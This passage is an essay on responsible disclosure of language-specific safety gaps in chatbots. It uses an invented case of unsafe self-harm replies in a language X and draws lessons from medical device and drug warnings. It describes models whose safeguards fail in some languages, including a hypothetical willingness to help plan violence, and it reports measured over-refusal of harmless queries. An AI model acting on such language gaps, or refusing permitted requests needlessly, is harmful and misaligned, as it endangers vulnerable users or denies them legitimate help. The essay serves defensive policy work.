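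On day 10, the developer's security team closes the report because nobody's data is at risk. The team directs her to a form for reporting harmful content, which has room for only one conversation. Under coordinated flaw disclosure, she could appeal to the panel. She has no such panel, so she writes to the company's safety researchers and hopes that somebody answers. She keeps counting the days from her first message, as CERT/CC would.

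On day 25, a safety researcher tries 20 of her requests, sees no unsafe answers and tells her he can't reproduce the gap. She explains that 20 requests would produce no unsafe answers about one time in five even if her figures were right. The company agrees to run the full set, but nobody on the team reads X. It takes until day 50 to find someone who can grade the answers, and that person confirms the gap.

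On day 70, the developer adds a filter and says the problem is solved. The linguist tests the 150 requests that she held back. Model M answered 12 of them unsafely before the filter and 6 after, a drop from 8% to 4%. But with so few requests, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −1.4 to 9.4 percentage points, so she can't rule out that the filter did nothing. She also finds that the model now refuses more harmless questions about medicines, which the developer hadn't checked.

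On day 84, the developer releases Model N and tells her her report is out of date. Several clinics still use Model M through their own apps, and nobody has tested Model N in X. She has six days to repeat her tests on Model N or publish results for a model the developer no longer promotes.

She publishes on day 90. The advisory names both models, gives Model M's rates before and after the filter, and says that Model N is untested in X. It includes the developer's reply and credits the people who helped her translate and grade. She posts it in English and X, but X speakers have no bulletin they regularly check for news about chatbots, so she also has to contact clinics and a radio station.

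By day 90, people in distress had used the chatbot in X for three months without a warning. If the researcher had treated the gap like a software flaw that attackers were already exploiting, she could have given the developer a week to check her results, then told the clinics and the radio station that Model M was unreliable in X on self-harm and medicines. The developer would still have had until day 90 before she published the full study.

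## What medical-device and drug warnings teach

For decades, drug and device makers and their regulators have had to warn particular groups of customers that a product works worse for them than for everyone else. Software vendors seldom have to do this. The results of these warnings have been mixed. In one case, the public warning came more than thirty years after the first evidence. In another, investors published the problem before the manufacturer had a fix, and made money from the alarm.

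### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the finger, measures how much of each the body absorbs, and converts the result to a percentage using a calibration that the manufacturer worked out on volunteers. Most healthy people get a reading between 95% and 100%. Testing blood drawn from an artery is more exact, but it is slower and painful.

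Hospitals widely adopted pulse oximeters in the 1980s. *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, a commentary on biased medical devices, cites a 1987 study that found them less accurate in patients with darker skin. *Update on the management of acute respiratory failure using non-invasive ventilation* describes a 1990 study by Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin of 54 patients on ventilators, 29 of them Black and 25 white. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (2022), Tobin and Jubran wrote that an oximeter reading of 92% had corresponded to a safe level of blood oxygen in 91.7% of the white patients but only 50% of the Black patients.

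They concluded that manufacturers had calibrated the devices mostly on white people, much as developers have written most safety examples for language models in English. They couldn't check this because the algorithms are trade secrets. Their 1990 paper recommended that manufacturers collect data from Black patients and recalibrate. Thirty-one years later, they knew of no manufacturer that had tried.

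This evidence was public. A laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, found the same bias in 2005 and again two years later. But many clinicians never heard of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oakland clinic gets medical device maker to disclose risk* (2024). One was Noha Aboelata, who runs a community clinic in Oakland and had focused her work on racial inequities in healthcare. If she could miss thirty years of published findings, an X speaker can't be expected to know what researchers have written about chatbots since 2023.

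The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, responded in 2013 with advice to manufacturers rather than users. It recommended that every oximeter study include at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the participants if that was more. Sleep Review reports that Kadija Ferryman and colleagues later searched 767 public summaries of oximeters that the FDA had cleared. Before the recommendation, 4.1% of the summaries mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 25% from 2016 to 2024. The recommendation probably had some effect, but three-quarters of the later summaries still didn't mention the subject.

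COVID-19 made the problem urgent, because hospitals were using oximeter readings to decide who needed treatment. In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study that used ordinary hospital records to find patients who had an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test within ten minutes of each other. They counted how often the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring reading, 92% to 96%, when the blood test showed a dangerously low level, under 88%.

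| Blood oxygen under 88% despite a reading of 92–96% | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 11.7% (88 of 749 measurements) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

The devices therefore missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The second set of records was already five years old, so someone could have found this pattern before the pandemic. Unlike the laboratory work, the study expressed the error as the chance of missing a patient in danger, which a doctor or a senator can understand more easily than an average error of a few percentage points.

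### What the oximeter warning let people do

The FDA issued a public warning on 19 February 2021, two months after the study and, as MedCity News (2021) reports, after a group of senators had taken up the matter. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeter Accuracy and Limitations* (2021) pointed out that the study relied on existing records and couldn't correct for every other difference between the patients, but it still warned users and promised further research.

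Clinicians who read the notice could treat a reading of 90% as anything from 86% to 94%, follow the trend instead of a single number, and look up the accuracy of their own brand. Patients at home learned to watch for symptoms such as shortness of breath or bluish lips, and not to rely on the device alone. The notice also gave doctors a better reason to order a blood test for a Black patient who looked ill but had a normal reading.

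But the warning was vague about who was at risk. Its advice listed skin pigmentation among factors such as cold fingers, smoking and nail polish, and only a later passage gave the threefold difference. Unlike someone who could remove her nail polish, a patient with dark skin could do nothing about the device's error, and the FDA didn't tell her which models were more accurate for her. Her doctor couldn't correct the readings by subtracting a few points from each one, because the error varies from person to person.

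*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu et al., 2023) shows how a small average error can matter. The study covered 24,504 COVID-19 patients at American hospitals. After adjustment for other factors, oximeters overestimated oxygen by only 0.93 percentage points more in Black patients than in white ones. But hospitals started certain treatments when oxygen fell below 94%, and a small error near that threshold can change the decision. The odds that an oximeter would fail to show a patient's need for treatment were 46% higher for Black patients. Patients whose need was missed got treatment after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for other patients, and had higher odds of returning to hospital within a month. The researchers found no significant difference in deaths.

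The hidden need was linked to delay and readmission regardless of the patient's race. More white patients (1,322) than Black patients (719) had at least one episode of dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading, because the study included more white patients. A warning that mentioned only Black patients could have falsely reassured everyone else. A notice that a chatbot is less safe in language X could falsely reassure English speakers in the same way. If the chatbot's unsafe rate is 8% in X and 3% in English, the notice shouldn't lead English speakers to dismiss the 3%.

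The size of the problem is still debatable. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found that 30 of 44 studies reported more overestimation in people with darker skin, but that the difference was often small and many of the older devices are obsolete. Published studies of language gaps have a similar limitation, because the models they tested are often no longer on the market.

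### From a warning to a standard

The FDA's 2021 notice didn't put a warning on the devices. In November 2023, Aboelata's clinic, Roots Community Health Center, wrote to oximeter manufacturers and threatened to sue. It relied partly on a California law that treats a device as misbranded if its labelling is misleading "in any particular", and argued that a label is misleading if it doesn't adequately explain the difference for darker skin. None of the companies replied, the Los Angeles Times reports, so the clinic sued. The lawsuit led to agreements in October 2024, nearly four years after the FDA's warning. Medtronic, a leading supplier, agreed to give California hospitals advisory labels and brochures, and three companies that sell directly to consumers agreed to label their products.

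In January 2025, the FDA proposed a much stricter test in a draft guidance document, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. A manufacturer would test the device on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The average error would have to differ by less than 1.5 percentage points between any two groups when true oxygen saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. A manufacturer that met these limits could state on the package that the device performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA would keep a public list of such devices. The agency also recommended that manufacturers test the oximeters they already sell.

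The draft would also shift the burden of proof to manufacturers. Studies that followed the 2013 recommendation were too small to detect differences between groups, as the FDA acknowledged, so a manufacturer could find no difference even if one existed. The draft would require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the limit, so a small study would fail even if the device worked equally well for every group.

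Developers could apply this rule to languages without waiting for a regulator. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model is about as safe in X as in English, and defines "about" as within 2 percentage points. It tests 100 requests in each language and gets an unsafe rate of 3% in both. The 95% interval for the difference is:

0 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 100) ≈ ±4.7 percentage points

The result is consistent with X being more than 4 points worse, so the developer couldn't make the claim. At the same rates, the developer would need about 560 requests per language to bring the interval within 2 points. Someone would have to choose the limit, and 2 points may be far too lenient for advice about self-harm, but readers can criticise a stated limit more easily than the word "comparable".

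The FDA hasn't yet finalized the standard. It had indicated that it would publish the draft by September 2024 but was three months late. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it up to its second tier of priorities for the coming year, which it will finish if it has the resources. The 2013 recommendation stands until then, as the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* confirms. Even the final version would be a recommendation that manufacturers could meet in some other way.

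Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Michael Lipnick and other specialists call the draft a great step forward but fear that it could have unintended negative consequences without refinement. Some manufacturers have moved ahead anyway, including Medtronic, which has obtained clearance for a new processor that it says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Researchers are still finding consequences of the old error. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which oximeter-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer breathing interruptions in Black patients than in white patients, which could make Black patients' sleep apnoea look milder than it is.

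The oximeter is a close analogy for a protection gap. It works worse for some users, they can't tell from using it, and publishing the problem would barely help a criminal. The thirty-year delay had no obvious benefit. The evidence sat in journals and no one was responsible for passing it on, which suggests that a delay in warning people about a language gap may also come mostly from inattention.

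### Carbamazepine

Carbamazepine treats epilepsy, bipolar disorder and some kinds of nerve pain. In rare cases it causes Stevens-Johnson syndrome or the related toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin blister and peel, sometimes fatally. The FDA estimated the risk at between 1 and 6 in 10,000 new users in countries with mostly white populations, and about ten times higher in some Asian countries.

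In 2004, a group in Taiwan found much of the explanation for the skin reaction to carbamazepine. All 44 patients in its study who had the reaction carried one variant of the HLA-B gene, compared with 3 of 101 patients who had taken the drug without trouble. In December 2007, the FDA warned that this variant occurs almost entirely in people with ancestry from broad areas of Asia. It told doctors to test patients from these populations before prescribing carbamazepine, and normally to choose another drug for anyone who tested positive. It also reassured people who had already taken carbamazepine for more than a few months without a skin reaction that their risk was low, so they didn't need to stop a drug that was controlling their seizures.

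The FDA named a group much more plainly in its carbamazepine warning than in the oximeter notice, but only to tell doctors whom to test. "Asian ancestry" is a crude measure of the risk. The variant occurs in more than 15% of people in some parts of south-east Asia and less than 1% in Japan and Korea, and most carriers who take the drug never have the reaction. If the FDA had simply called carbamazepine dangerous for Asians, many people who could safely take it would have missed out on a useful drug. Such a warning might also have encouraged the idea that something was wrong with the patients.

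There is good evidence that the test prevents the reaction. In a study published in 2011, doctors at 23 Taiwanese hospitals tested nearly 5,000 people who were about to start carbamazepine. They withheld the drug from the 7.7% who carried the variant and gave it to the rest. None of those who took it developed the syndrome, whereas about ten people in a group that size normally would.

The test was less effective in everyday practice. Chen, Liew and Kwan (2014) studied Hong Kong after its public hospitals began requiring the test in 2008. Severe reactions to carbamazepine disappeared, but many doctors avoided the test by prescribing other epilepsy drugs, including phenytoin, which can cause the same syndrome. The overall rate of severe skin reactions to epilepsy drugs hardly changed.

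A language warning is easier to target than the drug warning. Ancestry only suggests whether a patient carries the gene, so doctors need a test. A language gap depends on the language of the conversation, and every user knows which language she is writing in. But nobody can give X speakers a simple way to tell whether the model's advice about a medicine is among the unsafe 8%.

This makes the choice of alternative more important, and that choice can go wrong, as it did in Hong Kong. Suppose a clinic reads that Model M gives dangerous advice in language X and switches to Model N, which nobody has tested in X. It may have replaced a known risk with an unknown one of the same kind. A warning about Model M should therefore name an alternative that someone has checked in X, such as a helpline with staff who speak it, or state that no other model has been tested. It should also list the uses that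 are still reasonable. If the gap concerns self-harm and medicines, an X speaker who uses Model M to write letters has no more reason to stop than a patient who has taken carbamazepine safely for years.

### The St. Jude cardiac devices

Neither of these warnings helped anyone hurt patients. The case of St. Jude Medical, an American maker of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, is harder because the information could have helped an attacker. Patients kept a bedside transmitter, Merlin@home, that collected data from their implants by radio and sent it to their doctors.

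On 25 August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report alleging that attackers could use weaknesses in St. Jude's implant system to make an implant malfunction or drain its battery. The research came from MedSec, a small security company. Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it would profit if the price fell, and MedSec's pay depended partly on that profit. Neither firm had told St. Jude before the report came out. MedSec defended this by saying that St. Jude had a poor record on security and would probably have buried the findings. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% that day.

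The report left out the technical details needed to carry out the attacks, but it named the products and described what an attacker could do. It also included a cardiologist's advice that patients unplug their transmitters. St. Jude called the allegations false and misleading and sued both firms for defamation in September.

Outside experts couldn't settle the matter quickly. Researchers at the University of Michigan examined one of the alleged attacks and said the error messages shown as evidence could also appear when a working device wasn't connected to a heart. In October, security consultants hired by Muddy Waters' lawyers reported that they had reproduced serious attacks. Patients who followed the news that autumn had to decide whether to believe a company defending its products or investors who gained from patients' fear.

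The FDA gave its findings on 9 January 2017, 137 days after the report. It confirmed that someone who tampered with a transmitter could use it to reach a patient's implant and drain the battery or deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks. It knew of no patient who had been harmed. The same day, St. Jude released a fix that the transmitters would install automatically if patients left them plugged in and connected. The FDA therefore told patients to keep them plugged in and connected, the opposite of what the cardiologist had advised in August. It judged that the health benefits of monitoring outweighed the security risk.

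In April 2017, the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude in January, criticising the company for failing to deal properly with security risks that an outside assessment had identified in 2014. This supports MedSec's view that private knowledge hadn't been enough to make the company act. But it doesn't show that publishing without notice was necessary, because MedSec could have gone to the FDA, which had the power to demand a repair.

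The pacemakers needed a further update, which the FDA approved in August 2017, a year after the report. About 465,000 Americans had an affected device. Getting the update required a clinic visit, where staff installed the new software in about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Based on earlier updates, the company expected 0.003% of devices to stop working completely and 0.023% to lose their settings. At those rates, updating every device would cause about 14 to stop working and 107 to lose their settings. The update was meant to prevent attacks, but none were known to have happened. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at their next regular visit, rather than telling everyone to get it, and advised against replacing the implants.

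### What patients could do before the fix

Between August and January, the value of the St. Jude report to a patient depended on which decisions she still had to make. Someone about to receive an implant could ask her doctor for another manufacturer's model. For a patient who already had one, the early report mostly caused five months of worry, because she could do very little. Surgery to replace the implant was more dangerous than the risk of hacking, and unplugging the transmitter would have ended her monitoring.

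Chatbot users are much more like the first patient than the second. They decide whether to trust the model each time they open it, and they can easily take a question elsewhere. An early warning is therefore more useful to an X speaker than it was to most people with a St. Jude pacemaker. This applies to protection gaps and to gaps that expose X speakers to fraud, where they can at least be more careful. The exception is a misuse gap whose victims could be anyone, because those victims have no comparable decision to make.

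The 14 expected failures also have a parallel. A stricter filter in X would certainly block some harmless questions, but might prevent misuse that nobody has observed. The harm from a protection gap is much more certain, so the developer has a stronger reason to accept the drawbacks of a quick fix.

People who find language gaps can have financial interests too. A company that sells moderation software gains if people believe that a chatbot's own safeguards fail in X, and a rival developer gains if customers leave. The St. Jude case shows that a finder who stands to gain can still be largely right, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a report because of the finder's interest. But the finder should disclose that interest, and somebody without one should repeat the test before the finder advises people to change what they do. Muddy Waters and MedSec disclosed their interests, but patients still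 got poor advice about the transmitter because no neutral body had checked that advice.

### The duties behind the warnings

US law requires manufacturers and hospitals to pass on what they know about faulty devices, and FDA guidance adds a timetable for handling security flaws. Most of what patients learn about these faults therefore doesn't depend on short sellers.

| What happens | What must follow | Deadline |
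|---|---|---|
| A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so | The manufacturer reports it to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| A hospital learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death | The hospital tells the FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| A manufacturer repairs, relabels or withdraws a device to reduce a risk to health | The manufacturer reports the step to the FDA | 10 working days |
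| A manufacturer learns of a security flaw that leaves an unacceptable risk to patients | Under guidance from December 2016, it tells users, then distributes a fix | 30 days to tell users, 60 days for the fix |

The last row is a recommendation with an incentive. If nobody is known to have died or been seriously hurt, and the manufacturer meets both deadlines and shares information with others in the industry, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the duty to report the repair separately. Users hear about the flaw up to a month before the fix is due, along with what they can do in the meantime. This early notice is closer to what X speakers need from a developer than the usual software practice of staying silent until the patch is ready.

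Reports of individual harm would have done little to reveal the oximeter problem. If an oximeter shows a normal number for a patient whose oxygen is low and she gets worse, her doctors will probably blame the disease and not report the device. Even when people do report, the FDA can't calculate a rate, because it doesn't know how many times people used the device. Complaints about chatbots have the same two weaknesses. A family may never learn that a chatbot gave a relative bad advice in X, and fifty complaints in English against two in X may only show that the complaint form was in English. A developer needs complaints to discover kinds of failure it hadn't imagined, but it has to test the languages side by side to find a gap.

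The FDA also encourages manufacturers to report study results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The oximeter summaries show how weak this encouragement is when companies can ignore it and their studies are too small to reveal a difference anyway.

Labelling law is stricter. The FDA explains in its oximeter draft that a device is misbranded if its labelling is misleading or lacks adequate warnings. A device is also misbranded if required information isn't prominent and clear enough for an ordinary person to be likely to read and understand it. A company therefore can't comply by burying the warning in a technical manual. By the same standard, a system card written in English would fail X speakers.

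In October 2021, after consulting a committee of patients and carers, the FDA published advice on how to tell patients about security flaws in medical devices. It recommends using plain language and putting the most important information, and what to do about it, near the top. It also recommends weighing the risk against the benefit of continuing to use the device, and stating what the manufacturer doesn't yet know. A message on these lines about the invented gap in Model M might read: "This assistant gives unsafe advice about medicines more often in X than in English. Check any dose with a pharmacist. You can still use it for other tasks. We don't yet know whether our next version will be better."

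### Why chatbots are harder to regulate this way

A manufacturer needs the FDA's clearance before it can sell a medical oximeter, so the agency can ask for results by skin tone. Most general chatbots need no such permission, so someone else, probably a large customer, would have to ask for results in X before the product reached people. A hospital network that serves many X speakers could refuse to buy a chatbot until the developer had shown that its unsafe rate in X was within an agreed margin of its rate in English.

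The FDA reviews oximeters sold for medical purposes, but not those sold for "general wellness" or sport. When it announced the 2025 draft, the FDA said that many of the oximeters people can buy without a prescription are unreviewed, and that the new standard wouldn't apply to them. Yet a worried parent may use a wellness oximeter the same way a nurse uses a medical one. General chatbots are in much the same position, because their developers don't sell them as medical devices but people still ask them about chest pain and overdoses.

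Regulation may soon cover some chatbots. The FDA's list for fiscal 2026 included an unfinished document on the evidence the agency expects for digital mental health treatments. Taylor reports that drafting advice on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Such rules would probably cover a product that its maker sells to treat depression, but would be unlikely to cover a general assistant that a depressed person happens to confide in.

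Doctors can also check an oximeter against a measurement of arterial blood, and two hospitals that do so will largely agree about the error. There is no equivalent reference for a chatbot's reply about self-harm, and native speakers sometimes disagree about whether a reply is safe. A precise limit such as 1.5 points is therefore harder to justify for chatbots. Competent reviewers seldom disagree about the worst replies, so a developer could begin by setting a limit for those.

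The lack of clinicians is a more serious difference. The carbamazepine warning relied on doctors to decide whom to test and to explain the result. The FDA could leave patients to discuss the pacemaker update with their cardiologists. An X speaker using a chatbot has no clinician to consult, so the notice itself has to explain who is affected, what the risk means and what they can do about it.

A chatbot developer can reach users far more easily than a device manufacturer can. Medtronic has to print labels and rely on nurses to read them, and installing the pacemaker update required up to 465,000 appointments. A developer can put a notice in the chat itself the same day, so the cost of notifying users is a poor reason to delay.

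The remaining question is when the deadline for warning users should start. In the earlier invented case, the linguist reported a protection gap on day 0, and the developer confirmed it on day 50. If the developer had 30 days from its own confirmation to tell users, X speakers might not hear until day 80, and a slower investigation would delay the warning further. The rules on device injuries avoid this delay by requiring a manufacturer to report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have contributed to a serious injury, even if it has not proved the link. A careful test of 300 requests in each language, with the method attached, would meet that standard. Under the same rule, the developer would have warned X speakers by day 30 and described the finding as unconfirmed, as the FDA did with the oximeter study in 2021.

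## Matching the detail published to the kind of gap

Muddy Waters named St. Jude's products but held back the technical details of the attacks. Someone who finds an AI safety gap in a particular language can likewise publish part of what she knows, or tell different people different amounts. Two proposals from 2026, one from the AI industry and one from online safety researchers, would help her decide what to share and with whom.

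### Proposals between silence and full publication

The industry proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual testing, recommends that testers report results by language, type of harm and method of eliciting the answer, and by dialect or script where that matters. It also recommends that they report how often graders disagreed and keep high-risk test items private.

The forum leaves shared disclosure norms for future work, but it wants them to make methods and "aggregate results" transparent while keeping sensitive items private. This creates a loophole, because a developer could break down its results by language for its own staff, publish only the average, and say it had followed the advice.

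The brief covers only advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the case for secrecy is strongest. A developer that cited it as a reason to withhold results about self-harm would be misusing it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's director calls the forum an "industry-supported non-profit" and lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Published gaps would embarrass these companies, so outsiders should be wary of the forum's preference for privacy. But the forum recommends a more detailed breakdown of results than Anthropic gave in its September card, which pooled seven languages.

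An earlier document, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, gives a more detailed middle position. It sorts information from biological safety tests by who should see it:

| Audience | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings, limitations, and usually the models tested |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Detailed methods, full descriptions of the threat, detailed analysis |
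| Those responsible for the model's safety | Specific weaknesses that someone could exploit |

The forum would let specific weaknesses circulate more widely once they are fixed or a set period has passed, and it suggests 12 months. Specifics are harder to withhold for a misuse gap, because a report that names both the model and the language has already revealed most of the weakness.

The other proposal comes from Mustafa and Wu, whose review in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety included 27 safety tests. They recommend reporting results for each language by default, rather than as supplementary material. They cite a test in which the filter WildGuard scored 78.89 out of 100 at detecting harmful content in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.32 in Tamil. People in Singapore use both languages on the same platforms, so an average score would not accurately describe the filter's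 performance in either.

Even a published comparison with English can understate a gap. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a safety score of 0.65 on English prompts and 0.53 on prompts in four languages, where 1 is safest. English is one of the four and supplies a quarter of the prompts, so the average for the other three is (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.49, and the gap is 0.16 instead of 0.12. The model's score in one of those three languages could be much lower than 0.49.

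Mustafa and Wu also want testers to measure how often systems treat harmless messages as harmful (false positives) as carefully as they measure harmful answers. Only five of the 27 safety tests measured false positives systematically. In one of the five, Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but more likely to overreact to harmless requests. In another, filters that block statistically unusual text stopped 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found that, across 12 South Asian languages, some models refused harmless prompts and others let unsafe answers through.

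If a finder publishes the rate of needless refusals alongside the rate of unsafe responses, the developer will find it harder to improve its result just by refusing more, because the next test will show the rise in needless refusals.

Neither proposal settles how much to publish. The forum hasn't yet written its norms, and none of Mustafa and Wu's six principles deals with attackers who read the results. Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that nobody has shown better tests lead to safer products.

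### A decision rule

The finder should choose the level of detail at which the benefit to users plus the pressure for repair most exceeds the added misuse plus the harm to the language community. In symbols, she chooses the option *d* that makes *V(d)* largest:

V(d) = U(d) + R(d) − M(d) − C(d)

- d: a choice of what to reveal and to whom
- U: the harm that users avoid because they know about the gap
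- R: the harm avoided because publicity brings the repair forward
- M: the harm from any extra misuse
- C: the harm to the community, for example if the developer refuses more harmless requests or drops the language

A private report to the developer is the baseline, with V = 0, so R counts only the extra speed that publicity brings. If every public option has a negative V, the finder should keep the report private for now.

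She can apply the same test to a single detail. Adding the language's name to a notice is worthwhile if it adds more to U and R than to M and C. But some details are useful only together. Users can do little with the name of a language unless they also know which model and which subject to avoid, so she should compare whole notices as well as single details.

Some of the terms are much easier to estimate than others:

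| Term | What someone can estimate | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| U, benefit to users | The number of affected conversations, the unsafe rates, and how many users leave after a notice | How bad an unsafe reply is compared with no reply |
| R, pressure for repair | Repair times with and without publicity, though so far only for software | Whether this developer will respond |
| M, added misuse | Very little, since companies see only the misuse they detect | How many people would use the information, and how much harm they would do |
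| C, harm to the community | Extra refusals of harmless requests, before and after the notice | Stigma, surveillance, and the chance that the developer drops the language |

A developer could measure the share of users who leave by showing the notice to a random half of them a few days early, but an outside finder would have to guess. She can use the formula to see which guesses would change the decision and focus on those, although it won't make any guess more accurate.

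### First case: replies about self-harm

Suppose 200,000 people write to Model M in language X each month and 1% of them, or 2,000 people, bring up self-harm. Each gets one reply that matters. In tests, 8% of such replies are unsafe in X, compared with 2% in English. The gap therefore causes 2,000 × (0.08 − 0.02) = 120 extra unsafe replies a month, or 720 over the six months until the next model.

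A public notice leads a quarter of these people, 500 a month or 3,000 over six months, to switch to an alternative. If that alternative is as safe as Model M is in English, the notice prevents 3,000 × 0.06 = 180 of the 720 extra unsafe replies. An attacker gains almost nothing from the notice, so M is close to zero.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Unsafe replies averted in six months |
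|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| Only 2% of the people leave | 14 |
| The developer repairs the model after one month | 30 |
| The true gap is 2.5 points | 75 |
| The true gap is 9.5 points | 285 |
| The alternative gives unsafe replies 8% of the time | 0 |
| The alternative gives unsafe replies 12% of the time | −120 |

If the tester used 300 requests in each language, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 2.5 to 9.5 points. The notice helps even at the lower end, and it becomes harmful only if people leave for something worse than Model M. The finder should therefore check what people would use instead before she spends money on a more precise measurement.

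The worst alternative may be nothing at all. Suppose a safe reply to someone in distress does 1 unit of good, an unsafe reply does 5 units of harm, and no reply does neither. The average value of each option is then:

- staying with Model M: 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 5 = 0.52
- moving to the safer alternative: 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.88
- getting no reply: 0

Someone who finds the alternative gains 0.36, and someone who gives up on finding help loses 0.52. The notice therefore does more harm than good if more than 41% of those who leave give up (0.36 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.41). If an unsafe reply does 10 units of harm instead of 5, the threshold rises to 85%. In a place with no helpline, a notice that says only "don't use this chatbot" could easily be worse than no notice.

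The developer's reaction could also reverse the answer. Suppose everyone who leaves finds the alternative, so that the notice does 3,000 × 0.36 = 1,080 units of good. Suppose also that the developer, embarrassed by the notice, installs a filter that blocks safe and unsafe replies equally often. Blocking about 23% of the 9,000 remaining replies would cancel the benefit, since 9,000 × 0.23 × 0.52 ≈ 1,080. A filter that mostly caught unsafe replies would add to the benefit.

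R could be as large as U. After the notice, the 1,500 people who stay with Model M still get 90 extra unsafe replies a month between them. If publicity brings the repair forward by two months, it prevents another 180. No one has shown that publicity speeds up language repairs by that much, but here the finder doesn't need R to justify the notice.

She should therefore publish the language, the model, the subject and the size of the gap. She still has a reason to leave out the unsafe replies, because a person in distress might read them. She can share those privately with the developer and vetted researchers.

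### Second case: help with serious violence

Suppose Model M is more willing to help plan serious violence when asked in X than when asked in English. A public notice would protect few X speakers, because people can't avoid becoming victims by switching chatbots. U is therefore close to zero, so the decision depends mainly on whether publicity does more to speed up the repair or to attract misusers.

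Each entry below is the number of misusers multiplied by the months until the repair, and all the numbers are invented:

| Situation | Private report | Notice without the language | Notice naming the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer responds, and few misusers know | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| The developer ignores private reports | 4 × 12 = 48 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 12 × 3 = 36 |
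| Most misusers already know | 12 × 3 = 36 | 12 × 2.5 = 30 | 13 × 2 = 26 |

In the first situation, naming the language doubles the harm. The estimates for a private report and a notice that doesn't name the language are almost equal, and too rough to show which is better. The finder should start with the private report because she can still publish a notice later, but can't withdraw one that people have read.

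If the developer ignores her, the best option is to publish a notice that doesn't name the language. This puts pressure on the developer without telling misusers where to look. Naming the language is best only when most misusers already know about the gap, and she would need evidence for that, such as public posts that describe it.

Two other facts could change the answer. If the violence is likely to target X speakers, as it might in an ethnic conflict, she should warn community organisations directly, because they may be able to prepare for it. If experts find that the model's answers give no real help, neither secrecy nor a public warning would achieve much.

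Other companies may have the same problem as the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, including ways around a model's safeguards. It reports that this sharing led to concrete safety improvements in the first year. A finder who tells one member could ask it to alert the other five. She would have to contact developers outside the Forum herself, including xAI and the Chinese developers.

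She should also tell a government body that can judge the danger, such as an AI safety institute. Formal incident reporting rules probably won't require this, because the forum says such reporting normally starts with a specific event, and a test result may not count as one. If X speakers are a persecuted minority, she should tell an institute in another country rather than the government they fear.

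The two cases lead to different audiences for the same facts:

| Detail | Self-harm gap | Violence gap before repair | Violence gap after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a gap exists | Public | Developer and authorities | Public |
| Language and dialect | Public | Developer and authorities | Public, if other models don't share the gap |
| Size of the gap | Public | Developer and authorities | Public |
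| Type of harm | Public | Developer and authorities | Public in broad terms |
| Test requests and answers | Developer and vetted researchers | Developer and authorities | Vetted researchers |

### What a usable notice contains

A notice for the first case has to be short enough for a worried person to read and specific enough to act on. It could read:

> Model M 2.1 gives unsafe replies about self-harm more often in X than in English. If you are thinking about harming yourself, you can call the helpline below, where the staff speak X. In our September test, about 8 in 100 replies in X were unsafe (probably between 5 and 12), compared with about 2 in 100 in English (probably between 1 and 4). We tested only the northern dialect, and only replies about self-harm. We will test again by 1 March and post the result here.

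The dialect matters because a model can be safe in the standard form of a language and unsafe in the form people speak. Mustafa and Wu describe a study in which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese. Eighteen of the 27 safety tests they reviewed did not account for such variation. A notice that names only the language may therefore falsely reassure some speakers or alarm others.

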